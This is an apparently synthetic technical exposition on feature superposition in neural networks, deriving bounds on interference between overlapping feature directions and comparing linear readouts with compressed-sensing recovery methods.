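# Bounding interference between features in superposition: when it can be treated as small noise

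## Overlapping feature directions and the size of their interference

Superposition occurs when one layer of a neural network stores more features than the layer has dimensions. A layer of width d turns each input into d numbers, called activations. A feature is a property of the input that these numbers record, such as whether a text is a question or is about dogs. On the most common account, each feature has its own direction in the d-dimensional space of activations, and the network adds that direction to the activations when the feature is present. At most d directions in this space can be mutually perpendicular, so if a layer stores more than d features, some of their directions overlap. A measurement of one feature then also picks up a little of the others, and researchers call this unwanted part interference.

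Treating interference as small random noise is convenient and sometimes justified by a theorem, but in other cases it is an assumption nobody has checked. Checking matters because an error that is negligible for one feature on one input may not stay negligible across a million features or after many layers.

The idea has older roots in neuroscience and in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a mostly-zero list of numbers from a few measurements. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks trained to compress a list of synthetic features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. A network kept only as many features as the layer had dimensions when most features were active together, but it stored extra features in overlapping directions when they were rarely active. For example, five features in a plane formed a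 pentagon. Elhage and colleagues conjectured that large networks are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", though they thought it very unclear which of their toy-model results would carry over to real networks.

### Signal and interference in a readout

Write aᵢ for the direction of feature i and zᵢ for its value on a given input. The activations are then

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

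with m features in all and at most k of the values different from zero. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call this linear representation, and they keep it apart from the further claim that a linear measurement can get the values back out. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) builds part of that further claim into the hypothesis, by requiring directions that are well-behaved enough to make a sparse list of values recoverable. Either way the formula is a hypothesis about trained networks and not a fact of their design. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, point to concepts in language models that span several dimensions or vary along curves. The bounds that follow take the formula as given, with directions of length one and values between −1 and 1.

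A linear readout estimates feature i by taking the inner product of h with a fixed vector rᵢ. Substituting the sum for h gives

rᵢ·h = (rᵢ·aᵢ) zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (rᵢ·aⱼ) zⱼ.

The first term is the signal and the second is the interference. Shi and colleagues add a third term for the part of the activations that no feature accounts for. The simplest choice of readout vector is the feature's own direction, rᵢ = aᵢ, which makes the signal exactly zᵢ.

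A separately chosen readout vector can work better than the feature's own direction. Garg and colleagues give the example of two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not perpendicular. Both features can be read exactly if each readout vector is perpendicular to the other feature's direction and scaled to give 1 on its own feature. Interference therefore comes from overlap between a readout vector and the directions of other features, not from overlap between the feature directions themselves.

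When m is greater than d, this remedy cannot work for every feature. The products rᵢ·aⱼ form an m-by-m matrix whose rank is at most d, because the vectors have only d coordinates. Reading every feature without interference would require this matrix to be the identity, which has rank m. Choosing the readouts by least squares still lowers the average error. For uncorrelated, zero-mean features of equal variance σ², Shi and colleagues give a minimum of σ²(m − d) for the total squared error of any linear readout. When each feature is read with its own direction, the minimum is σ²m(m − d)/d, which is larger by a factor of m/d. But when the directions are spread evenly enough to attain both minima, the least-squares readout is just each feature's own direction multiplied by d/m, so it shrinks signal and interference by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

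Garg and colleagues also show that a readout vector can be almost perpendicular to the direction of the feature it reads, provided the vectors are long. If both vectors have length close to one and the error is small, they must be nearly equal, so a feature's own direction is the natural readout to analyse first.

### The size of the sum

Random directions give the basic scale of the overlap aᵢ·aⱼ. Suppose aᵢ is a fixed unit vector and aⱼ is drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions. In coordinates whose first axis points along aᵢ, the overlap is the first coordinate of aⱼ. The squares of the d coordinates sum to one and have equal averages by symmetry, so the squared overlap averages 1/d. The overlap therefore has a typical size of 1/√d and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

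The interference on feature i is a sum of at most k such overlaps, each weighted by a feature value. Positive and negative terms partly cancel. The overlaps are independent with mean zero, so their variances add, and the total variance is at most k/d. The typical interference is therefore about √(k/d) when the active values are close to 1. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, use the same scale and point out that it controls only a single decision. For example, in a layer of width 4,096 that stores a million features, with 64 active at a time, one overlap is about 0.016 and the interference on one readout is about 0.125, against a signal of 1.

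The interference grows as √k only because the terms partly cancel. If every active feature pushes the readout of feature i in the same direction, the interference grows in proportion to k. The coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different feature directions, gives a bound for this case. Each of the k terms is at most μ, so the interference is at most kμ, whichever features are active. For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, μ is about 0.11, so with k = 64 the bound is about 7. Activating the 64 features whose directions have the largest inner products with aᵢ would produce interference of about 4, four times the signal, so the bound is too high by less than a factor of two.

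No arrangement of the directions brings the coherence down to zero once m exceeds d. The Welch bound, from 1974, states that

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

Shi and colleagues derive the bound from the matrix of all inner products aᵢ·aⱼ. Its diagonal entries are ones, so its eigenvalues sum to m, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared inner products, and it is smallest when d eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, so it is at least m²/d. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves at least m(m − d)/d, spread over m(m − 1) ordered pairs. The largest squared overlap is at least the average, so it is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)).

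When m is much larger than d, the right-hand side is close to 1/√d, the typical size of the overlap between two random directions. Arranging the directions carefully can reduce the few largest overlaps but barely changes the average. In the illustrative layer, the best possible arrangement has a mean squared overlap only 0.4 per cent below that of random directions. Elhage and colleagues similarly distinguish coherence, which measures only the largest overlap, from the sum of squared overlaps, which enters the training loss of a purely linear network. The Welch bound also limits the coherence argument, which is informative only while k is well below √d. With 64 active features in 4,096 dimensions, kμ is at least 64 × 0.0156, almost exactly 1, for any choice of a million directions.

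### Three directions in a plane

The smallest instructive case has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. Each pair has inner product −1/2, whose magnitude equals the Welch bound for m = 3 and d = 2. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in their trained toy models, and Shi and colleagues worked out what a decoder can recover from it.

Suppose only the first feature is active, with a positive value t. The three readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into t, 0 and 0. This recovers all three feature values exactly from two dimensions, however large t is.

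If the first two features both have value 1, the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU keeps the two active features but at half their true values. If the values are 1 and 0.4 instead, the second readout is −0.1, and the ReLU sets it to zero even though the feature is present. If all three features have value 1, their directions sum to the zero vector. The activations are then identical to those of an empty input, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs. Each feature in this case receives two nonrandom interference terms of size μ with the same sign, which is the worst case of the coherence argument.

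Clipping also helps in arrangements other than triangles. Elhage and colleagues observe that, with a ReLU, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active, and that a negative bias, a constant subtracted before the ReLU, removes small positive interference as well. The bias also lowers the readouts of active features, and the trained pentagons compensated with slightly longer directions. Clipping cleans only the readouts of absent features, because interference on a strongly present feature passes through the ReLU along with the signal.

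How much this helps depends on how often features occur together. Shi and colleagues represent two features in a single dimension, with directions +1 and −1, each present independently with probability p. A ReLU decoder errs only when both are present, which happens with probability p², and it explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. At p = 0.05 that is about 95 per cent, whereas no linear decoder explains more than half at any p. But the 95 per cent is an average over inputs, and when both features are present the ReLU decoder outputs zero for each.

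### From one readout to all of them

The figure √(k/d) describes a typical readout. A layer with a million readouts will also produce atypical ones, and counting those takes a bound on the probability of large values. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves one with explicit constants. The assumptions are that the directions are independent and uniform on the sphere, that the set of active features is fixed in advance, and that the feature values lie between −1 and 1 and do not depend on the directions. Then for any feature i and any t > 0,

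P(|interference on feature i| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2k)).

The proof starts from a single overlap u. Its even moments are no larger than those of a normal variable with variance 1/d, and its odd moments are zero, so the average of exp(λu) is at most exp(λ²/(2d)) for every λ. Once aᵢ is fixed, the overlaps with the other directions are independent, so the averages multiply across the active features. Markov's inequality turns this product into a tail bound, which is smallest at λ = dt/k. For k = 1, the result has the same form as the inequality Garg and colleagues use to bound the coherence of random directions.

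The step from one readout to all m uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. It holds however the events depend on one another, at the price of overcounting when they tend to happen together. Here it puts the probability that any readout is off by t or more at no more than 2m exp(−dt²/(2k)). Set this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, the interference on every readout is then below

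√(2k ln(2m/δ) / d).

The bound depends on the number of features only through a logarithm. Even so, for the illustrative layer and δ = 0.01 it is 0.77, about six times the typical interference. The obvious rule is to count a feature as present if its readout exceeds 1/2. Although that threshold is four standard deviations above zero, about thirty out of a million absent features will exceed it on an ordinary input.

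This fixed-input guarantee holds with high probability for any one set of active features chosen without regard to the feature directions. The coherence bound kμ is a uniform guarantee, which covers every allowed set at once, but making the bound small requires a much wider layer.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, supply the definition that much later work builds on. A layer has an ε-linear representation of its features, on a given set of inputs, if there are readout vectors r₁, …, rₘ such that

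|rᵢ·h − zᵢ| < ε

for every feature and every input in the set. Hänni and colleagues state this for features that are either 0 or 1, and they let the readout include a constant offset. If kμ is below ε, the feature directions themselves serve as the readout vectors.

The definition is stricter than the usual test of linear separability, which requires only that a hyperplane separate the inputs that have a feature from those that lack it. The margin can be arbitrarily thin, and Hänni and colleagues prove that the logical AND of two separable features may remain inseparable after a further layer. A fixed small ε rules out such thin margins. The definition is also stricter than requiring a small average error after a ReLU, the criterion that fits the experiments of Elhage and colleagues. Two features represented by opposite directions in one dimension meet the average criterion when p is small,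 but they fail the ε-linear one for every ε up to 1/2, because the activations are the same when both features are present as when neither is.

### Controlled approximation and assumed noise

An approximation is controlled when its error has a proved bound that falls to zero at a stated rate as a small parameter falls to zero. For one readout on one input, the small parameter is √(k/d). For all readouts on one input, it is √(k ln m / d), up to constants and the failure probability. Both bounds require the directions to be random and independent of which features are active. For all readouts on all inputs, kμ suffices without any randomness, and μ can be computed from the directions.

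Proving a bound on interference is different from assuming that the interference terms are independent and treating their sum as normal noise with variance k/d, even where the two give nearly the same number. Vompa first proves a bound, then estimates the failure rate by replacing the proved tail with a normal one. Simulations tested the estimate with 40,000 trials per setting, widths from 64 to 512, and between 512 and 4,096 features. The estimate approached the observed failure rate as failures became rare. However, the simulations drew directions at random, which makes the interference terms independent by construction, so they test the normal approximation but not the independence assumption. Vompa acknowledges that nothing guarantees uniformly distributed directions in a language model.

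Independence between the errors of different features is a further assumption. In the triangle, the three readouts always sum to zero. More generally, m linear readouts of d activations satisfy at least m − d exact linear relations, so they cannot all be independent over the inputs to a fixed network.

In a trained network, the directions are fixed, and the data that shaped them also determine which features occur together. Vompa mentions that "Christmas" and "December" co-occur and can point in similar directions. Even a slight tendency of this kind adds interference that grows with k rather than √k. If the active features all have value 1 and their average overlap with aᵢ is c rather than zero, they add a systematic interference of about kc. This exceeds the random part once c is greater than 1/√(kd). In the illustrative layer, this threshold is an average overlap of 0.002, an eighth of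 the size of a single random overlap.

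## Reading every feature with one linear map

A linear map that reads a whole layer consists of m readout vectors, chosen once and applied to every input. The tail bound for random directions already gives a width at which such a map works. Solving it for d instead of for the error shows that

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

keeps every readout within ε of the true feature value with probability at least 1 − δ. For a fixed error and failure probability, this width is of order k log m. This is the fixed-input guarantee. A uniform guarantee, for every input with k active features, costs roughly another factor of k, and Garg and colleagues proved that no choice of feature directions and readout vectors avoids more than a small part of that cost.

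### A guarantee for one input

Vompa states the fixed-input guarantee in a form that leaves room for noise from outside the features. A fraction α of the tolerated error ε goes to this noise and the rest to interference. The other assumptions are those of the tail bound. If

d ≥ 2k ln(2m/δ) / ((1 − α)² ε²),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the interference on every readout stays below (1 − α)ε. Reserving half of the error for noise quadruples the required width.

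A companion lemma requires the noise coordinates to be independent with mean zero, to have tails that fall at least as fast as those of a normal variable, and to have a scale at most of order αε/√ln(2m/δ). Vompa does not specify the constant. If the noise is also normal, with standard deviation s in each coordinate, then its inner product with any unit vector has standard deviation s, so s ≤ αε/√(2 ln(2m/δ)) is enough.

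The fixed split simplifies the proof but requires a larger width than necessary. A readout is accurate whenever interference and noise together stay below ε, and Vompa points out that either can be larger when the other is smaller. Since the two are independent, their variances add, and the tail bound holds with k/d + s² in place of k/d. With a million features, 50 of them active, ε = 0.5, s = 0.039 and a total failure probability of one per cent, an even split requires a width of about 31,700, while the combined bound requires about 10,000.

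The proof uses k only as an upper limit on the sum of the squared active values. If those values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the sum is about k/3, so a third of the width gives the same absolute error. This reduction in width is less of a gain than it seems, because weak features are harder to tell from absent ones. Rescaling the activations, as the normalisation steps in language models do, makes no difference because it multiplies signal and interference by the same factor.

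### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

When d = 4,096, m = 1,000,000 and k = 50, with every active value equal to 1 and no outside noise, the interference on one readout has standard deviation √(50/4,096), about 0.11. The usual estimate for the maximum of m normal variables puts the largest interference over all features at √(2k ln m / d), about 0.58. This estimate is slightly high at finite m, and the typical maximum computed directly from the normal distribution is 0.55. Both exceed 1/2. On a typical input, about six of the million readouts are off by more than 1/2, and about three of those are absent features with readouts above 1/2.

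With δ = 0.01, the factor 2k/ε² is 400 and ln(2m/δ) is 19.11, so Vompa's lemma guarantees an error below 0.5 at a width of 7,646. Lowering the failure probability δ to one in a million raises the required width only to about 11,300. Reducing the error has a larger effect because the width grows as 1/ε². With δ = 0.01, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes about 191,000 dimensions. For the same δ and a width of 4,096, the lemma guarantees an error below 0.5 for at most 26 active features.

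These widths are close to what random directions actually require. Under the normal approximation, the failure rate is one per cent at a width of about 6,600, so the lemma's width is about a sixth larger than necessary. The union bound is nearly tight here because large errors on different readouts seldom coincide. Once the active features and their directions are given, the activation vector h is fixed, and the directions of the absent features are independent of h and of one another, so their readouts are independent too.

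Identifying which features are active also doesn't require an error below 1/2 on every readout. Vompa treats the two kinds of error separately. A single threshold separates active from absent features if the largest readout of an absent feature is below the smallest readout of an active one. The largest error among a million absent features is typically much larger than the largest among 50 active ones. In the example, the highest absent feature typically reads about 0.53 and the lowest active one about 0.76. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.62 identifies all 50 active features, with no false positives, on about 98 per cent of inputs at the original width of 4,096. This result assumes that every active feature has the value 1, since a feature with the value 0.5 would usually fall below the threshold.

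Vompa tested the normal approximation behind several of these figures in simulations with 2 to 24 active features and error thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Vompa ran 40,000 trials per setting and compared predicted and observed failure rates only where at least 100 trials failed. This cutoff keeps the statistical error of the observed rate to about 10 per cent and limits the comparison to failure rates of at least 0.25 per cent. The predicted failure rate was too high at k = 2, where the same overlap disturbs both active features and the union bound counts it twice.

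The million-feature layer lies outside the simulated range in width, number of features and number of active features. The relevant comparison is how far into the tail the tests reached, which was about five standard deviations on a single readout, corresponding to a failure rate of 0.25 per cent across 4,096 readouts. The example's error threshold of 0.5 is at 4.5 standard deviations, within that range. The one-per-cent failure rate at a width of 6,600 corresponds to 5.7 standard deviations, somewhat beyond it.

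### From one input to every input

Vompa's theorem applies to one fixed set of active features at a time. For each set, a random draw of the feature directions succeeds with probability 1 − δ, but the draws that fail may differ from set to set. A network uses the same directions for many inputs with different active sets, so the theorem alone does not guarantee that one draw works for all of them.

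Most inputs are still read accurately if they come from a distribution that is independent of the directions. Averaged over draws of the directions, the share of inputs with a bad readout is at most δ. By Markov's inequality, that share exceeds √δ in at most a fraction √δ of the draws. In the example, a δ of one in ten thousand requires a width of about 9,500. With probability 99 per cent over the draw of directions, every readout then has an error below 0.5 for at least 99 per cent of inputs.

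Covering all inputs also requires a union bound over the active sets. There are about e⁵⁴² ways to choose 50 features from a million. The interference is linear in the feature values, so it is largest in magnitude when they are all 1 or −1, which adds 2⁵⁰ sign patterns for each set. The logarithm in the width formula grows from 19 to 596, and the width from 7,646 to about 238,000. The logarithm of the number of sets is roughly k ln(m/k), which contributes a second factor of k and makes the width of order k² log(m/k).

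Garg and colleagues reach nearly the same order through the coherence μ. They give every coordinate of every direction the value 1/√d or −1/√d at random, bound the probability that one pair overlaps by more than ε/k, and apply the union bound to all pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, a width of

d = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

makes μ smaller than ε/k, so that k overlaps cannot add up to ε. This proves that a width of order k² log m suffices for a uniform guarantee. In the example it comes to about 645,000 dimensions for a million features, which barely counts as superposition. The figure is higher than 238,000 because the coherence argument allows for k overlaps that all have the largest possible size at once.

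At a width of 4,096, the coherence argument gives no useful bound. Random sign vectors can have coherence as low as 2√(ln m / d), a result from Boris Kashin's 1974 work that Malykhin (2024) recalls in *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix*. Here that coherence is 0.116, so the certificate kμ is about 5.8, while the signal is 1. As in the earlier example with 64 active features, a sharper analysis would not give a guarantee either, because the worst active set for a typical feature produces interference of about 3.2.

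### Why the cost is nearly quadratic

That failure concerns random directions, each used as its own readout vector. Carefully chosen directions and readout vectors might do much better. Shi and colleagues note that, in general, the limits of a coherence certificate do not rule out a better construction. Ruling one out requires an argument that covers every possible set of directions and readout vectors.

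The products cᵢⱼ = rᵢ·aⱼ form an m-by-m matrix C. Its rank is at most d, so it cannot be the identity, and the problem is how closely a low-rank matrix can approximate the identity.

A short calculation already forces quadratic growth. Scale each readout so that cᵢᵢ = 1. In any row, the k largest off-diagonal entries must have magnitudes that sum to less than ε, because some allowed input activates exactly those features with signs that make the contributions add. Every other entry in the row is then smaller than ε/k. The squares in one row therefore sum to less than 1 + ε² + mε²/k². As in the derivation of the Welch bound, the square of the sum of the diagonal entries is at most the rank times the sum of all squared entries. (Singular values take the place of eigenvalues, because C need not be symmetric.) It follows that

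d ≥ m / (1 + ε² + mε²/k²).

When m is much larger than k², the right-hand side is close to k²/ε². For a million features, 50 of them active, and ε = 0.5, it is about 9,900, or about 9,700 if the signal cᵢᵢ may differ from 1 within the tolerated error. So no arrangement of a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, with any linear readouts, can keep the error below 0.5 for all inputs with 50 active features. The same calculation rules out 33 or more active features in 4,096 dimensions, whereas the union bound over active sets guarantees success only up to five. Neither argument shows whether 6 to 32 active features are possible.

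What this calculation lacks is any growth with log m. Garg and colleagues obtain it from a stronger result on near-identity matrices. Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, considers an n-by-n matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries at most η in magnitude, where η lies between 1/√n and 1/2. He proves that its rank is at least

c log n / (η² log(1/η))

for some constant c > 0. For symmetric matrices, the calculation with squared entries gives n/(1 + (n − 1)η²), which stays below 1/η² however large n becomes. Alon gets past this ceiling by raising every entry of the matrix to a power p. The ones on the diagonal remain ones, and the other entries shrink to at most ηᵖ. The rank rises, but only to a limited extent. In a matrix of rank d, each entry is an inner product of two vectors with d coordinates, and the p-th power of such a product expands into monomials of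 degree p. There are (d + p − 1)!/(p!(d − 1)!) of these, so the new rank cannot exceed that number.

We now choose p so that ηᵖ is about 1/√n, which makes p about ln n / (2 ln(1/η)). With off-diagonal entries of this size, the simple bound shows that the new matrix has rank at least n/2. Comparing n/2 with the number of monomials shows that d must be at least of order p·n^(1/p). Substituting for p turns n^(1/p) into 1/η², which gives Alon's bound. Both the factor log n and the loss of log(1/η) come from p.

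The proof has to find many entries above ε/k in a single row of C, because one entry of that size causes an error of only about ε/k. Applying Alon's bound once to the whole matrix, with η = ε/k, would show only that at least one such entry exists. Garg and colleagues prove that such a row exists by contradiction, starting from a width that is too small.

They apply the rank bound to every submatrix that keeps the same r = m/(4k + 1) features as rows and columns. The rank of a submatrix cannot exceed d. If d lies below Alon's bound for matrices of size r, then any group of r features contains a pair in which one feature's readout picks up more than ε/k from the other. (The diagonal entries may be as small as 1 − ε, and rescaling the rows to correct for this affects only the constant.)

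Turán's theorem converts this statement about groups into a lower bound on the number of interfering pairs. Suppose each feature is a point, and two points are joined if their features interfere in this way. Every group of r points then contains at least one joined pair. Turán's theorem gives the largest number of edges a graph can have without containing r points that are all connected to one another. The graph whose edges are the unjoined pairs contains no such r points, so the theorem limits its number of edges. At least m²/(2r) − m/2 pairs must therefore be joined, and this bound equals 2km for the chosen r.

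Each joined pair supplies at least one off-diagonal entry of C with magnitude above ε/k. With 2km such entries in m rows, some row i has at least 2k of them, and at least k of those have the same sign. Consider the input that sets these k features to 1 and leaves feature i absent. Readout i should be zero, but its magnitude exceeds k × ε/k = ε. This contradicts the guarantee, so the width must have been at least of order

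(k²/log k) log(m/k),

with a constant that depends on ε. When m is much larger than k, this falls short of the sufficient width k² log m by a factor of about log k.

Malykhin had outlined in 2024 how to count the large entries of a near-identity matrix by combining a rank bound with Turán's theorem. His main theorem shows that if a matrix is within 1/3 of the identity in every entry and its rank is at most a fixed multiple of log m, then interference must be widespread, with a constant share of all entries having magnitude of order 1/√d or more. Wider layers can concentrate the overlaps in fewer pairs. Malykhin notes that matrices exist in which only a share of about log m / d of the entries are nonzero, which would be 0.3 per cent for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. The interference remains, because the average squared overlap cannot fall much below 1/d. The few overlapping pairs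 would therefore have inner products of about 0.27, and two active features with overlaps of the same sign would push a readout past 1/2.

Neither asymptotic theorem is very informative about a layer with a million features. Garg and colleagues leave the constant in their lower bound unspecified and state the bound for ε above √5·k^(3/2)/√m, which is 0.79 in the example. At ε = 0.5 and k = 50, the condition requires more than 2.5 million features. They regard the restriction as minor because they have in mind values of k of order log m, but here k is 50 and ln m is only 14. The logarithmic gain also requires a very large matrix. With η = 0.01, squaring the entries improves on the simple calculation only when the matrix has more than about 100 million rows. For the example, the explicit figure of 9,700 is therefore more informative than the asymptotic formula.

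### Separate readouts, a bias and an activation function

The lower bound holds even if a feature's readout vector differs from its direction. The proof uses only the rank of the matrix of products rᵢ·aⱼ, which is at most d for any choice of the two sets of vectors.

This generality matters because feature directions can crowd together without interfering, so a proof can't establish interference just by showing that a million directions in a narrow layer must crowd together. Garg and colleagues construct an example from nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ and two further vectors a* and b*, nearly perpendicular to these and to each other. They set aᵢ = cᵢ + λa* and rᵢ = cᵢ + λb*. With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two readout vectors, while a feature's direction and its own readout have a cosine of only about 0.1. Yet rᵢ·aⱼ is close to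 1 for i = j and close to 0 otherwise, because a* and b* are nearly perpendicular. The construction saves no width. The sufficient width is still of order k² log m, and the factor (1 + λ)⁴ in their bound makes it 256 times larger for λ = 3 than for λ = 0.

With a bias and an activation function, a readout can sometimes do more than a linear map. For example, a ReLU recovers three features from a plane when only one is active. But Garg and colleagues prove that the required width is still of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) when each readout only has to detect whether its feature is present, rather than approximate its value. In this relaxed task, features are either 0 or 1, and each readout has its own threshold tᵢ. For every input with at most k active features, the readout must exceed tᵢ when its feature is present and stay at or below tᵢ otherwise.

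The proof changes only in its last step. We can scale each readout to give 1 on its own feature. The threshold must then be below 1 to detect the feature when it occurs alone, and at least 0 so that an empty input doesn't trigger a detection. The same counting finds 2k entries in one row with magnitude above 1/k. If k of these are positive, activating the corresponding features pushes the readout above 1 and produces a false detection. Garg and colleagues spell out only this case, but negative entries lead to a similar failure. If k − 1 of them have magnitude above 1/(k − 1), activating the corresponding features alongside the feature being read pushes the readout below 0, so the feature is missed.

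Any increasing activation function reduces to this case, because applying it after a bias preserves the order of the readouts. If its output separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it, so does a threshold on the linear readout. The explicit calculation for the example still works, but gives a slightly weaker bound. Subtracting a suitable constant from each row of C centres its off-diagonal entries around zero and changes the rank by at most one. The sum of squares then shows that even detecting 50 active features by thresholds requires at least about 9,200 dimensions.

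The ReLU examples in one and two dimensions do not conflict with the lower bound, because the bound requires success on every allowed input and they fail on some inputs with more than one active feature. Shi and colleagues caution that average accuracy under a particular distribution can behave differently. The bound also applies only when each feature has its own readout. A decoder that compares many readouts before assigning any value, such as the sparse optimisation methods of compressed sensing, can work with less width.

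### Two candidate small parameters

Suppose the feature directions are random and each feature is read with its own direction. If k log m / d is small, interference can be treated as a small error on any input chosen independently of the directions. If k² log m / d is small, even the largest error over all inputs with k active features is small, including inputs that training or an adversary might select because their features overlap badly.

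In both cases the error is on the order of the square root of the ratio. With natural logarithms, k ln m / d is 0.17 in the example, and the leading estimate √(2k ln m / d) gives the maximum of 0.58. The other ratio, k² ln m / d, is 8.4, and √(4k² ln m / d) gives the certificate of 5.8. Because of the square root, a ratio that looks small can leave a substantial error. To reduce the estimate from 0.58 to 0.1, k ln m / d would have to fall to 0.005.

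A layer can satisfy the fixed-input guarantee at a width where a uniform one is impossible. For example, with a million features and 50 active, a layer of width 8,000 with random directions has a more than 99 per cent chance of keeping every readout error below 0.5 on any one input fixed in advance. A uniform guarantee needs a width of at least 9,700, so at width 8,000 some inputs with 50 active features must produce a readout error of at least 0.5, whatever directions and readout vectors the layer uses.

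## Recovering features by sparse optimisation

The limits on linear readouts come from reading each feature separately. When "dog" is active, it slightly shifts the readouts of nearly all the absent features. A decoder can instead consider all the features together, searching for a short list of active ones that reproduces the whole activation vector. Once "dog" is on the list, the decoder needs no further features to explain those shifts. The interference remains in the activations but no longer causes an error. Compressed sensing gives conditions under which this search finds the right list. For a uniform guarantee with random directions, searching this way lowers the sufficient width from order k² log(m/k) to order k log(m/k).

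### Minimising the sum of absolute values

Let A be the d-by-m matrix whose columns are the feature directions, so that h = Az. When m exceeds d, infinitely many lists of feature values ẑ satisfy Aẑ = h. The natural choice is the list with the fewest nonzero values, but trying every set of 50 features out of a million would take about e⁵⁴² attempts. ℓ1 minimisation replaces the number of nonzero values with the sum of their absolute values, called the ℓ1 norm and written ‖ẑ‖₁:

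minimise ‖ẑ‖₁ subject to Aẑ = h.

This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard algorithms solve efficiently.

For example, the three directions at 120 degrees in a plane sum to zero, so adding the same constant c to all three feature values leaves the activations unchanged. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the candidates are the lists (1 + c, c, c), whose ℓ1 norm is |1 + c| + 2|c|. The norm is smallest at c = 0, where it equals 1, and rises on either side, to 1.3 at c = 0.1 and 1.1 at c = −0.1. The decoder therefore returns the correct list, (1, 0, 0).

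The method can fail when two features are active. If the true values are (1, 0.4, 0), the list (0.6, 0, −0.4) produces the same activations with a smaller norm, 1.0 instead of 1.4. But if feature values cannot be negative, then c, the amount added to every value, cannot be negative here. The norm is then 1.4 + 3c, which is smallest at c = 0, so the method recovers the true list, including the second feature, which a ReLU readout misses.

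### The coherence condition

Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, gave a condition that depends only on the coherence μ. ℓ1 minimisation recovers every list with k active features exactly if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

The proof uses the fact that any other list producing the same activations differs from the true list by a nonzero vector v with Av = 0. Taking the inner product of this equation with aᵢ gives vᵢ = −Σⱼ≠ᵢ (aᵢ·aⱼ)vⱼ, so |vᵢ| is at most μ(‖v‖₁ − |vᵢ|). Each |vᵢ| is therefore at most μ/(1 + μ) times ‖v‖₁, and under the condition any k entries make up less than half of ‖v‖₁. Adding v to the true list can lower the ℓ1 norm only at the k active features, and it raises the norm by a larger total at the others, so the true list is the unique minimum.

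In the triangle, μ is 1/2, so the condition allows only one active feature, as in the example. For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, μ is about 0.11 and the condition allows about five. By the Welch bound, μ cannot fall below roughly 1/√d, so no arrangement of a million directions at this width could raise the limit above 32.

When every active feature has value 1, a thresholded linear readout separates active from absent features under the same condition. The readouts are at least 1 − (k − 1)μ for active features and at most kμ for absent ones, and the first bound is larger exactly when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. This condition therefore allows no more active features for sparse optimisation than for thresholding. However, sparse optimisation returns exact values and also works when some active features are much weaker than others.

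Greedy decoders share this advantage. Orthogonal matching pursuit selects the feature with the largest readout in magnitude, fits the values of all the features selected so far by least squares, subtracts their contribution from the activations, and repeats. Tropp's *Greed is Good* gave a sufficient condition for both this method and ℓ1 minimisation to succeed. If the strongest active feature has magnitude M, its readout is at least M(1 − (k − 1)μ) in magnitude, and no absent feature's readout exceeds Mkμ. Under the coherence condition, the first bound is larger than the second, so the first selection is correct. The remainder after subtraction is also a combination of active features, so the same argument applies to each later selection until the decoder has found all k.

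### Restricted isometry

The coherence condition considers directions two at a time. The restricted isometry constant δₛ instead measures how far any s directions, taken together, are from being perpendicular. It is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ)‖z‖₂² ≤ ‖Az‖₂² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖z‖₂²

holds for every list z with at most s nonzero values, where ‖z‖₂ is the ordinary length of z. The relevant constant for k active features is δ₂ₖ, because two such lists can differ in up to 2k places. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, no two lists with k active features produce the same activations. The activations then determine the features, though finding them might still take an exhaustive search.

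A somewhat smaller constant makes ℓ1 minimisation succeed, even with noise and with features that are only approximately sparse. Suppose the activations are Az plus noise of length at most ν, and the decoder minimises ‖ẑ‖₁ over all lists with ‖Aẑ − h‖₂ ≤ ν. *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing* (2008), by Emmanuel Candes, proves that if δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, which is about 0.414, then

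‖ẑ − z‖₂ ≤ C₀ ‖z − zₖ‖₁/√k + C₁ν.

zₖ is z with all but its k largest values set to zero. If exactly k features are active and there is no noise, both terms are zero and recovery is exact.

The proof limits the error vector e = ẑ − z in two ways. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2005) calls these the tube and cone constraints. Since Aẑ and Az both lie within ν of h, the length of Ae is at most 2ν. Since ẑ has the smallest norm among the allowed lists, the sum of the absolute errors outside the k largest features is at most the sum inside plus 2‖z − zₖ‖₁. The error is therefore concentrated on relatively few features. A nearly preserves the length of such vectors, so e can be long only if Ae is long.

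Working through the inequalities with δ = δ₂ₖ gives

C₀ = 2(1 + (√2 − 1)δ)/(1 − (√2 + 1)δ) and C₁ = 4√(1 + δ)/(1 − (√2 + 1)δ).

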